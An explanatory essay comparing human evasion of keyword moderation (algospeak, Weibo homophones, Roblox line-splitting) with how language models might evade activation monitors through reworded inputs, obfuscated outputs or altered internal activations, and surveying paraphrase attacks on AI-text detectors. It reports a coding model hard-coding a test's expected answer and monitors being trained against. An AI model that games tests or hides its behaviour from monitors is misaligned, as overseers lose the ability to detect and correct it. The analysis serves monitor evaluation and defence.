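# Can a language model evade activation monitors as users evade keyword moderation?

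## What keyword filters and activation monitors read

Keyword moderation automatically removes or masks messages that contain words on a list. Its best-known weakness is respelling. If the list contains "police" and a user writes "p0l1ce", the filter finds no match, but people can still easily read the word. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, gives "p0l1ce" as an English parallel to a habit of Chinese video creators, who replace characters in their captions with Latin letters that viewers can still decode.

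Activation monitors are a newer kind of detector, built for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They raise an alarm when a user asks for something harmful or when the model itself misbehaves, for instance by deceiving the person it works for. One way to catch either is to have a second language model read the first model's input and output. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, call this a text monitor and point out that calling it frequently adds cost and delay. An activation monitor reads numbers the first model already computes while processing the text, so it can check every word with little extra computation.

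Whether rewording can defeat such a monitor, as respelling defeats a word list, depends in the first place on what the two detectors read.

### Keyword filters

To set up a keyword filter, the owner of a channel or forum writes a list of phrases, and the platform removes any comment that contains one of them or holds it for a person to review. *Tools Against Harassment Empowering Content Creators*, a study by the American anti-hate organisation ADL, describes these filters as the main tool creators have for moderating comments on the major platforms. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) calls this approach crude because the filter checks only for a matching phrase and ignores everything else about the comment, including who wrote it.

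Some tools accept more complex rules. AutoMod, which moderators of online communities use, allows conditions such as "include", "exclude" and "start with", as well as regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many strings. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) cites earlier research in which users struggled to foresee all the spellings that could get past a filter, so its own system automatically generates some variants, such as plurals and verb tenses. But a broader pattern still matches only characters, so it misses a euphemism spelled nothing like the banned word and flags a programmer's question about how to "kill" a frozen program.

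### From text to activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) set out the same computation. In every layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, a feed-forward network then transforms each vector by itself, and the layer adds both results to what was there before:

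h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

An activation is the vector h that the model computes for one token at a given layer. In the four base models that Tsatsos studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), h contains between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

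Attention makes an activation depend on context, unlike an entry on a word list. The list has one entry for "kill", but the activation at "kill" depends on all the words before it, and the activations at later tokens depend on "kill" and the words around it. By the end of a sentence, the activation vector may carry something about what the sentence asks for, along with a good deal about spelling, grammar, tone and topic, all mixed together in the same few thousand unlabeled numbers.

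### How a linear probe scores an activation

Developers train a probe to get a usable signal from those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, whose findings informed the monitors that Google runs on its Gemini models. The researchers run texts labeled harmful or harmless through the language model, save the activations from a layer near the middle, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label from those activations, without changing the language model.

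A linear probe is the simplest such classifier:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b so that p comes out near 1 for harmful texts and near 0 for harmless ones. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when p exceeds a threshold. (A text has many tokens, and probes differ in how they average or otherwise combine them.)

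A toy example with a three-number activation shows how rewording can affect the score. Let w = (1, −0.5, 2), b = −1 and the threshold be 0.5. A harmful request produces h = (2, 1, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2.5, adding b gives 1.5, and p is 0.82, so the alarm goes off. The user then rewords the request, and the activation moves a long way, to (4, 1, −0.5), but the weighted sum is still 2.5 and p is still 0.82. Another rewording moves the original activation a shorter distance, to (0.5, 1, 0.25), but p drops to 0.38 and there is no alarm. As Tsatsos explains, the probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along w, so movement at right angles to w doesn't change it. The total distance a paraphrase moves the activation is therefore a poor guide to whether it evades the probe.

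For comparison, Tsatsos also trained a text-only classifier of the same type as the probe, but with word counts in place of activations, so that each word in the vocabulary has its own weight. A keyword filter is the simplest classifier of this kind. It gives every banned word a weight of one and every other word a weight of zero, and removes any text whose total is above zero. All three compute a weighted sum, but the filter and the text-only classifier apply it to word counts, while the probe applies it to activations. The probe will behave much like a word list if w lines up with whatever the model computes when certain alarming words occur, but not if w lines up with what the request means. The formula allows either, or any mixture of the two.

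### Sparse autoencoder features

Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples and yields one direction for one purpose, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many directions at once without labels. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. An encoder maps each activation onto a much larger set of units, called features, and a decoder approximates the activation as a weighted sum, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … plus a constant, where each d is a fixed direction and each f measures how active that feature is. A penalty during training keeps most of the f's at zero, so only a handful of features are active on any given token. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active to work out what it might stand for. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) reports that features often correspond to specific tokens, grammatical structures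 or semantic patterns. A monitor can raise an alarm when a chosen feature passes a threshold. What that feature responds to matters a great deal for evasion, because a feature that is active on only a single token works almost like an entry on a keyword list.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless requests the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four harmful requests, a true positive rate (TPR) of 75%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to zero and the TPR to 50%.

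AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the scores without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

An operator, however, has to pick a threshold, and harmless traffic usually outnumbers harmful traffic by a wide margin. Take a million requests of which one in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor with a TPR of 90%. It produces 900 true alarms. At an FPR of 5% it also produces 49,950 false ones, about 55 for each true alarm; at 1% the figure is about 11. The general rule, for a share π of harmful cases, is

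share of alarms that are true = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read records of an AI agent's tool calls rather than its activations. When 2% of sessions were attacks, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. False alarms take up reviewers' time. They do more harm if the monitor blocks conversations, because blocking too many makes a service unusable, as Alfano and colleagues warn. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

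For these reasons developers tend to fix a low FPR first, such as 1% or 5%, and then measure the TPR at that setting, which can be far worse than the AUROC suggests. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text and reached an AUROC of 0.957 at recognising high-stakes inputs. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of those inputs. Another of Gao's monitors, which used only activations, had an AUROC of 0.922 but at its 5% setting caught none of the 38 test cases in which an agent carried out instructions planted by an attacker. False alarms also accumulate. If a harmless task goes through ten independent checks, each with an FPR of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Setting a strict threshold also takes data. By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless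 examples to be 95% confident of staying under a 5% FPR, and about 300 for 1%.

A low FPR makes evasion easier because it requires a higher threshold, so a harmful request's score has less far to fall before the monitor misses it. A paraphrase can therefore greatly reduce the TPR at 1% FPR while barely changing the AUROC.

### Three kinds of evasion

A user can reword the input, which is the closest equivalent to writing "p0l1ce" to evade a keyword filter. The model stays the same, and its activations change only because the text has changed.

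A model that is penalised in training whenever a monitor raises an alarm might drop the bad behaviour, or it might keep the behaviour and change the text it writes. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of coding models trained against deception detectors, classifies such outcomes. The *Obfuscation Atlas* slides call the change in output an "obfuscated policy" and give the example of a program that just returns the number a test expects, with a note justifying the shortcut as "simple and effective".

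A model can also change its internal representation. The text and behaviour may stay the same, but after training the model computes different activations for them, and w·h falls below the threshold. The slides label this "obfuscated activations". Keyword moderation has no counterpart, since a keyword filter reads the same characters that people do. To tell a changed representation from a changed text, a researcher can feed the new text to the model as it was before training. If the probe flags the text on that model but not on the trained one, the representation has changed.

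Learned avoidance occurs when training reduces a monitor's alarms without removing the behaviour, by changing the model's text or its activations. It doesn't require the model to intend anything, only a training process that keeps whatever scores better.

### What keyword evasion depends on

Respelling a word works against a word list because the filter depends on the word's form. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik et al., 2026), a study of about two million messages from the children's gaming platform, attributes part of the evasion there to the gap between how people read and how software matches strings. An activation monitor would depend on form if its score followed lexical cues, which are words or short phrases that tend to accompany harm but are not themselves harmful. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, gave early reason to hope that monitors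 avoid this problem, finding simple probes competitive with text classifiers and more robust under adversarial pressure. But a probe can be more robust than a text classifier and still depend a good deal on wording.

Evasion also requires changing the form of a message without losing its meaning. This is easy on a social platform, because the filter and the audience are separate and human readers can work out almost any misspelling. With a language model, the audience is the same system whose activations the monitor reads. A paraphrase helps the user only if the model understands it, and in that case some trace of the meaning presumably exists in the model's activations, though perhaps at another layer or in a direction the probe doesn't measure.

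Finally, the evader needs feedback. Roblox replaces blocked words with hash signs, and Kaushik and colleagues watched users see the masking, reword and try again. Even poor feedback can shape behaviour. Zhao argues that creators act on what they believe the platform moderates, which may differ from what it does moderate. With activation monitors, the amount of feedback varies. An ordinary user may see a refusal or nothing at all, and can then only produce a blind paraphrase, one made without the detector's score. A rewriter who has the score can produce a guided paraphrase, and a training algorithm with the monitor in its reward receives a score for each of thousands of attempts. An activation monitor might meet one of these conditions and fail another, so each condition needs its own test.

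## How users get around keyword moderation

People who expect a platform to remove or bury certain words often disguise or replace them, a habit known as algospeak. For example, "unalive" stands in for "dead", "die" or "kill". The blogger Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, notes that people born in the last century usually don't know what it means, while it is ordinary vocabulary for those who grew up in this one. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, define algospeak as a deliberate change to the surface of a message, such as its spelling, wording or symbols, that makes automated detection less likely but lets the intended audience recover the meaning. Unlike a secret code, algospeak usually has to be understood by strangers, because its users want an audience and are trying to exclude only the software.

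Field studies of Instagram, Weibo and Roblox give some idea of how well this works.

### Respelled hashtags on Instagram

Around April 2012, Instagram banned some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put a content advisory on others. Chancellor and colleagues later studied the community that used these hashtags, in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016). They started with nine tags that were still searchable, found 72 related ones, and collected 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014, excluding posts tagged as being about recovery. They found 17 restricted tags among the most popular ones, and 672 respellings of those 17. Posts with a respelled tag drew more likes and comments than posts without one.

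Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, took the 2.4 million posts that contained at least one of these tags and measured how much the respellings differed from the originals. They used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For example, #anarexia is one edit from #anorexia, and #anarexyia is two.

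About 52% of the posts contained a respelled tag, and the share was 13 percentage points higher after the ban than before. The respellings also became more extreme. The study's regression coefficients imply that the odds of a post containing a tag four edits away from the original grew by about 3.5% to 4% a week, or roughly six- to eightfold over a year. The odds for tags one edit away fell slightly.

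To check whether the ban caused the respellings, Stewart and colleagues looked at Twitter, which had not restricted these tags. In a sample of 4,043 tweets, 15% contained a respelled tag, and the share did not change significantly after April 2012. Only 23 tweets had a tag more than one edit from the original. A general fashion for odd spelling should have shown up on both sites, so the ban is the likelier cause, although the Twitter sample is small and the two sites had somewhat different users.

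However, edit distance is a poor measure of how hard a tag is to read. The three most common tags at a distance of four were familiar tags with added digits, underscores or repeated letters, which readers understand easily. The rise in edit distance therefore shows that users moved away from the word list, but not that their tags became harder to understand. Posts with more heavily altered tags even received slightly more likes, though not more comments.

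### Sound-alikes on Weibo

The Instagram data show that respelling spread, but not whether it kept a particular post from being removed. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, tested this directly on Weibo, a Chinese platform that combined keyword matching with large numbers of human censors. Many Chinese characters share a sound, and Weibo users already made use of this. For instance, they wrote "river crab" in place of "harmonize", slang for censorship, because the two sound almost the same in Chinese.

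The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and made a second version of each, replacing the sensitive words with sound-alikes. They then posted both versions from 12 new accounts and watched the posts for 48 hours.

| | Unaltered posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
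| Average time before such a removal | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |
| Lost when the account became unusable | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

The study's best-known result, that altered posts lasted three times as long as unaltered ones, covers only posts that Weibo removed one at a time. Only 31 unaltered posts were removed this way. Far more disappeared when Weibo blocked or froze the accounts that had published them. After 48 hours, altered and unaltered posts had survived at about the same rate.

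Weibo also accepted nearly all the unaltered posts, rejecting 7 at submission, compared with 10 of the altered ones. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest that the censors may have been lenient because the accounts had no followers and many of the posts concerned old news. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewording delays removal than that it prevents it. A few extra hours can still matter, because users can forward a post while it is still up.

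To test whether people could understand the altered posts, the researchers recruited 22 native speakers online, told them that some words had been replaced with sound-alikes, and collected three readings of each post. The readers reported difficulty in only 52 of 1,824 readings, and for 605 of the 608 posts, most of the post's readers had no trouble. They were much worse at naming the original words, recovering all of them in 30% of readings and at least half in 60%. Some readers may have overestimated how much they understood, but a reader can also follow what a post is about without knowing exactly which word the writer avoided. Background knowledge helped. Two of the three posts that most of their readers found confusing were about events from nearly two years earlier, and the key words of each story had been replaced.

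### Retries in Roblox chat

Live chat lets users try again within seconds. Kaushik and colleagues recorded chat in four Roblox games during 2024 and 2025 and found that the platform had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, about 4% of the total. To study evasion, they chose 94 of the users with at least seven masked messages and read 12,612 messages, stopping when they found no new techniques.

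The workarounds fell into six categories. Users altered the spelling of a masked word, replaced letters with digits or symbols, used abbreviations and code words, or rewrote the whole sentence. Some tried one variant after another to find out what the filter allowed. Most often, users split a message over several lines so that no single line contained enough to trigger the filter.

Adding words to a list does not stop splitting, because each fragment may be an ordinary word or a few stray letters, and the message appears only when the lines are read together. Kaushik and colleagues propose judging a window of conversation instead of one message at a time. They concede that doing this for every user would take a lot of computing power, and suggest reserving it for people whose messages the filter has already masked repeatedly. A small group of users accounted for most of the masking. Splitting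 within a single conversation should be less of a problem for an activation monitor, since a language model's activations at the last line also depend on the lines before it.

We can't use the study to estimate how common evasion is on Roblox or how often each technique succeeds. The researchers picked users whom the filter had caught many times, and they saw only the moderated chat, so they had to infer the text replaced by hash signs from the surrounding messages.

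*Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes Roblox's filter as a combination of rules and small specialized models, which are good at finding listed words but poor at recognizing new ones. In March 2026 Roblox announced a third component, much larger models that decide the cases the small ones are unsure about. The company reports better detection of letters swapped for digits or symbols, and a twentyfold reduction in missed attempts to share or ask for personal information. It gives no comparable figure for false alarms. Kaushik and colleagues made their recordings before this change, so some of the techniques they saw may work less well now.

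### How far a message can be altered

A user could defeat almost any filter by changing every word, but then nobody would understand the message. Fillies and colleagues turn this trade-off into a simple model. Let d be the amount of alteration, for example the number of words changed. The share of readers who still understand the message is

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

This is a falling S-shaped curve. β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers are lost, and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. The chance of detection, D(d), follows a similar curve with a midpoint of its own. Someone who wants to be understood and to escape detection would choose the d that maximizes

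U(d) × (1 − D(d))

The paper defines a text's Majority Understandable Modulation (MUM) as the smallest amount of alteration at which fewer than half of readers can work out what the writer meant. The general MUM is the average over many texts.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the filter or the reader fails first. Suppose both curves have a steepness of 2, the filter loses half its detections at two altered words, and half the readers stop understanding at three. The writer does best at the midpoint, an average of 2.5 altered words, where about 73% of readers understand the message and it escapes detection 73% of the time, for a product of 53%. If the midpoints are swapped, so that half the readers are lost at two words and half the detections at three, the highest product the writer can reach is 7%.

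Fillies and colleagues tried to measure both curves. They wrote 20 short sentences of Covid misinformation and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, pick the six words in each that contributed most to its classification as misinformation. A researcher then altered one to five of those words, starting with the most important. Seven strategies, including respelling, emojis and code words, produced 700 altered sentences. Seven language models then had to say whether each sentence contained misinformation and, in a separate test, reconstruct the original words.

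Respelling did little to hide the misinformation. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, still flagged more than 80% of the sentences when five words were respelled. The paper attributes this to language models having learned the familiar rules behind swaps such as "3" for "e". Code words hid the misinformation far better. In the fitted curves, half the detections were lost at between 1.7 and 3.7 code words, depending on the model. But all seven models lost the ability to reconstruct the original words sooner, at between 0.5 and 1.2 code words. This matches the unfavourable version of the example above, in which the reader fails before the detector.

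These numbers probably understate how well people understand code words, which would hardly be worth using if the numbers applied to people. The test was very strict, because a model had to reproduce the original words almost exactly. A reader can fully understand "passed away" without guessing that the writer first thought of "died". The Weibo readers reported no difficulty in 97% of readings but recovered every original word in only 30%. The experiment by Fillies and colleagues also included no people, and its sentences came without the shared background that algospeak relies on. In their model, shared background raises β. Readers may have had to guess at "unalive" at first, but not after seeing it hundreds of times.

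Using language models as readers is less of a drawback when studying activation monitors, because a language model would also be reading the reworded request. The experiment suggests that code words can keep the model from understanding a request as well as keep the detector from flagging it. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because carrying out a request is a different task from reconstructing its original wording.

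### Feedback and the spread of variants

The hash signs on Roblox give users unusually quick feedback. Since March 2026 the platform has also rewritten profanity into milder language and notified everyone in the chat. The company wants this feedback to teach users the rules, but it can also help users find a wording that gets through.

Roblox found in its own experiments that warnings and short suspensions reduced the number of filtered messages by 5%. But that number could fall because users became more polite or because they got better at evading the filter. Penalties resulting from abuse reports fell too, by 6%, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement because other players can report messages that the filter missed. A drop in any monitor's alarms is ambiguous in the same way, since it could reflect better behavior or better evasion.

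On Instagram, variants spread over months and years, mostly through new members. Stewart and colleagues found that members in their first ten weeks used the most heavily altered tags, especially those who went on to stay for a long time. Members moved back towards the standard spellings the longer they stayed, while the next newcomers arrived with more extreme ones. Someone maintaining a filter who studied only established members would have underestimated the change.

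It isn't clear why newcomers led. Stewart and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag of their own. Some may have been banned users who had come back with fresh accounts, had learned from the ban, and were trying harder to avoid another. The data can't separate these explanations, because they record when an account first used one of the tags, not when its owner joined Instagram.

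Variants can also spread with little feedback on whether they work. Dash points out that "unalive" may have spread simply because people believe platforms punish the plain words, a belief few are willing to test. Zhao similarly argues that creators respond to the moderation they perceive. A variant's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it works. Of the three field studies, only the Weibo study compared posts of the same messages with and without the alteration, and it found that the alteration delayed moderation but gave no lasting protection.

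### The cost of a wider word list

Platforms can respond by adding the variants to the list. This is fairly practical for a respelling that nobody would type for any other reason, but it still takes some care. Chancellor and colleagues searched for respelled hashtags using patterns that allowed repeated letters, then checked the matches by hand.

Sound-alikes are much harder to block because many of them are ordinary words. Qu reported in *Weibo vows to regulate homonyms, 'misspelt' words* that in 2022 some users wrote "Helan", the Chinese name for the Netherlands, when discussing bank protests in Henan province. A filter that blocked "Helan" would also remove posts about the Netherlands.

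Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated how many harmless posts Weibo would block if it filtered sound-alikes of censored keywords. They generated 8,400 sound-alikes for 422 keywords and searched for them in 11.7 million ordinary posts, finding an average of 5,510 matching posts per keyword. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day at the time, so the filter would block about 47,000 harmless posts per keyword per day. For all 422 keywords, the total is nearly 20 million a day, or a fifth of everything posted.

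The estimate is rough. Adding up the matches for each keyword counts a post twice if it matches two keywords, which makes the total too high. But the paper's procedure averages the matches over a keyword's sound-alikes, and a platform that blocked all of them would catch more posts than that average. Even a true share of a few percent would be a serious problem for a service whose purpose is to let people post.

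The platform could instead have people check the matches. At 50 posts a minute, which the researchers take as the speed of an efficient censor, checking 47,000 posts takes more than 15 hours a day for each keyword. For 422 keywords, that is about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts. Random substitution makes this worse, because users don't settle on one replacement that the platform could add to its list.

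In July 2022 Weibo tried to widen its filter anyway, announcing a campaign against sound-alikes and deliberate misspellings that spread what it considered harmful information. The state newspaper Global Times reported that the company planned to improve its keyword recognition software as part of the campaign. In October 2024 the Chinese authorities began another campaign against sound-alikes, variant characters and obscure slang. China Digital Times, a site that follows Chinese censorship, collected reactions from internet users. Many blamed the censors for the coded language, saying that so many words were banned that ordinary people had to use abbreviations and sound-alikes to express themselves. Once harmless users write this way too, a coded word is weaker evidence that a post is harmful, and adding it to the list produces even more false alarms.

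## Paraphrase against classifiers trained on text

A platform that doesn't want to keep adding words to a list can train a classifier instead. The simplest kind learns a weight for each word or short run of letters, like the text-only classifier that Tsatsos compared with a probe. Larger ones also learn how words combine. Because a classifier scores the whole message, it can flag a threat that contains no listed word and let through a harmless message that contains one.

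That dependence also creates a weakness that word lists don't have. Suppose a classifier adds up the weights of all the words in a message and flags any total above 1. It flags an insult with a weight of 1.5. If the writer adds six friendly words that each weigh −0.1, the total drops to 0.9 and the classifier misses the message, although it is just as insulting and a word list would still catch it.

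### Altered spelling and added words

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues tested seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research, five based on words and two on short runs of characters. They automatically altered the hateful posts in each test set and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). They then retrained the classifiers with altered posts added to the training data. The table gives the results for one classifier of each type.

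| Alteration | Word-based | Word-based, retrained | Character-based | Character-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | | 0.75 | |
| Typos | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Digits for letters | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common words added | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The word-based classifier replaces every word it did not see in training with the same placeholder. Without spaces, a whole post becomes one placeholder, and retraining can't recover what it said. The character-based classifier still has most of the letter sequences to go on. Retraining worked best against digits, because the same digit always replaced the same letter, and less well against typos, which vary. (The word-based classifier learned from Twitter posts and the character-based one from Wikipedia comments, so the two differ in more than design.)

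The classifiers also relied heavily on particular words. When Gröndahl and colleagues inserted a swear word into "I love you", the score from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, rose from 0.02 to 0.77. Four of the research classifiers labelled between 60% and 77% of offensive but non-hateful posts as hateful. A fifth did much better, but only because many of the words were missing from its vocabulary and its training had linked the placeholder for unknown words to harmless posts.

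Distribution shift lowered scores as much as some of the deliberate alterations did. A classifier that scored 0.83 on Twitter posts like those in its training data scored 0.14 on Wikipedia comments. Part of that drop comes from the labels, because the Twitter dataset marked racism and sexism while the Wikipedia dataset marked personal attacks.

### Paraphrasing AI-written text

Much of the evidence on rewriting whole passages comes from studies of detectors, software designed to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Others use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since AI-written text tends to be more predictable.

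Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained a language model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and used it to paraphrase each text once, without consulting the detectors. At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT, which relies on how predictable a text is, caught 70.3% of the original texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It caught 28.7% after the lightest paraphrase and 4.6% after the heaviest, which also reordered the content. By an automatic measure, 94% of the heaviest paraphrases were closer in meaning to the original than the average pair of human paraphrases are to each other. The detection rate of OpenAI's trained classifier fell less, from an already low 21.6% to 14.8%.

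As a defence, the researchers proposed that the company running a language model store everything the model writes in a database. To check a suspicious text, the company searches the database for the closest match and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. With 15 million stored passages and a 1% false positive rate, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia.

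The defence works because it searches by content, which a paraphrase keeps. Surprisingly, a standard search method based on shared words did better than one that compared vectors representing meaning, so even the heaviest paraphrases evidently left enough words in place to identify the source. The method caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens to search with, and its success rate on Wikipedia fell by almost ten percentage points as the database grew from 1 million to 15 million passages. It can't cover models that people run on their own computers. It also needs a stored original, which a company can have for its model's output but not for a harmful request that a user has just made up.

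Newer detectors withstand the same paraphraser much better. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied it once to texts from 11 AI models and tested nine detectors at thresholds that gave a 1% FPR on unaltered human writing. Binoculars caught the most unaltered AI text, at 74%, and caught 68% after paraphrasing. All nine detectors caught fewer AI texts after paraphrasing, yet AUROC rose for five of them. Shill and Nandi attribute the rise to traces left by the paraphraser, which make AI texts score more alike. The paraphraser also leaves traces in human writing, and Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts after paraphrasing, up from 1%.

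Swapping about a fifth of the words for synonyms was more effective, reducing Binoculars' detection rate to 30%. Binoculars measures how predictable the words are, and synonyms tend to be less predictable than the words they replace. The study describes the two trained classifiers as barely affected, and their AUROCs hardly changed. At the 1% threshold, however, one classifier's detection rate fell from 24% to 16% and the other's from 23% to 17%, losses of about a third and a quarter. Invisible characters and look-alike letters did the most damage to some detectors but were the easiest to counter, because simple cleaning of the text restored most or all of the detection rate.

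Rewriting a text can make trained classifiers less accurate even when nobody is trying to fool them. *ARB* (2026), which introduces a set of matched texts for testing detectors, cites an experiment with classifiers that were nearly perfect on ChatGPT's answers. They lost 12 to 13 percentage points after the answers were translated, summarized or paraphrased.

How much a change made without seeing the detector's score matters depends on what the detector has learned to rely on. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The base model had learned only to continue text, while the instruction-tuned one had further training as an assistant. When both continued human-written sentences, the commercial detector GPTZero gave the base model's text an average 96.7% probability of being human, and the tuned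 model's text 30.3%. Since both texts were machine-written, the detector apparently responds to traces of assistant training, which AI text usually has but doesn't need to have. Text without those traces can get past the detector even if the user never sees its score.

People can detect paraphrased AI text better than classifiers trained on text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), five experienced readers judged 60 articles, half of them AI-written and then paraphrased. Their true and false positive rates were almost the same as on articles without paraphrasing.

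### Blind and guided paraphrase

Krishna and colleagues noted that someone with access to a detector could generate several paraphrases and keep one that passed. Two later studies measured how much such feedback helps. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) compared paraphrases made with and without detector feedback on eight detectors, including two that look for watermarks, which are statistical patterns deliberately embedded in a model's text. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) made a similar comparison on four detectors with about 30,000 texts. Ranganath and Ramesh also trained a rewriter on detector scores, so that it needed no feedback when used.

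The table shows the average TPR across detectors at a 1% FPR. Each study used a different language model to rate quality from 1 to 5, so the ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Text | TPR, Cheng and colleagues | Quality | TPR, Ranganath and Ramesh | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | | 45.0% | |
| Blind paraphrase | 28.1% | 4.75 | 28.4% | 3.78 |
| Blind, three rounds | 21.5% | 4.26 | | |
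| Guided by selection | 7.7% | 4.48 | 21.7% | 3.77 |
| Guided by training | | | 2.4% | 2.51 |

The difference between the blind and guided rows measures the effect of optimization pressure. In Ranganath and Ramesh's study, choosing the best of four paraphrases lowered the TPR by a further 6.7 percentage points without reducing quality. Training lowered it by 26 points, but used about 240,000 scored attempts. Cheng and colleagues consulted the detector throughout the rewriting instead of once at the end, which may explain why their guided paraphrases did so much better than choosing the best of four.

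The extra evasion from guided paraphrase doesn't come simply from changing the text more. In Cheng's experiment, three rounds of blind paraphrase reduced quality more than guided paraphrase did, but left the true positive rate almost three times as high.

The trained rewriter reached 2.4%, or near-total evasion, partly because many of its outputs were no longer faithful paraphrases. Ranganath and Ramesh used another model to estimate the probability that the original and the rewritten text each implied the other. The average was 0.97 for blind paraphrases and for those chosen from four, but 0.32 for the trained rewriter, whose training had rewarded evasion far more than preserving meaning.

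Keeping a detector's score secret offers only partial protection, because paraphrasing guided by one detector often evades others. The trained rewriter cut the TPR of MAGE, the strongest of the four classifiers, from 84.3% to 8.9% without ever receiving its scores, though MAGE's AUROC fell only from 0.983 to 0.891. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, guidance helped less against the watermark detectors. One of them caught 15.5% of texts after three blind rounds of paraphrasing and 13.1% after paraphrasing guided by a trained classifier. The classifier's scores contain no information about the watermark, so they could hardly help remove it.

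In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained language models to write text that scored as human on Fast-DetectGPT, a predictability detector. The training lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, while a detector that compared writing style stayed at 0.96. The style detector had the advantage of 100 examples of each model's writing from before the training, but a detector that used the same examples to compare meaning reached only 0.66. Imitating particular human authors did defeat the style detector on single documents, though it recovered when it could examine several documents together.

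People with no technical skill can also use guided rewriting. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), two leading commercial detectors missed more than 96% of AI-written texts after a commercial rewriting service had processed them.

### Training on disguised words

Platforms can also train models on disguised text. In *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023) wrote software that disguises words in English, Spanish, French, Italian and German by swapping characters, inserting punctuation or reordering syllables. They used its output to train a model to find disguised words in a sentence and classify the type of disguise. The model reached an F1 of 0.88.

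The model detects the disguise itself, so it can flag a suspicious word without identifying what the word means. That is useful against someone who respells a banned search term. But the researchers generated the disguises in the test data with the same software, so the score doesn't measure how the model would handle a kind of disguise that the software can't produce. Gamers also respell words for fun, so a platform would still have to work out which disguised words concealed something harmful.

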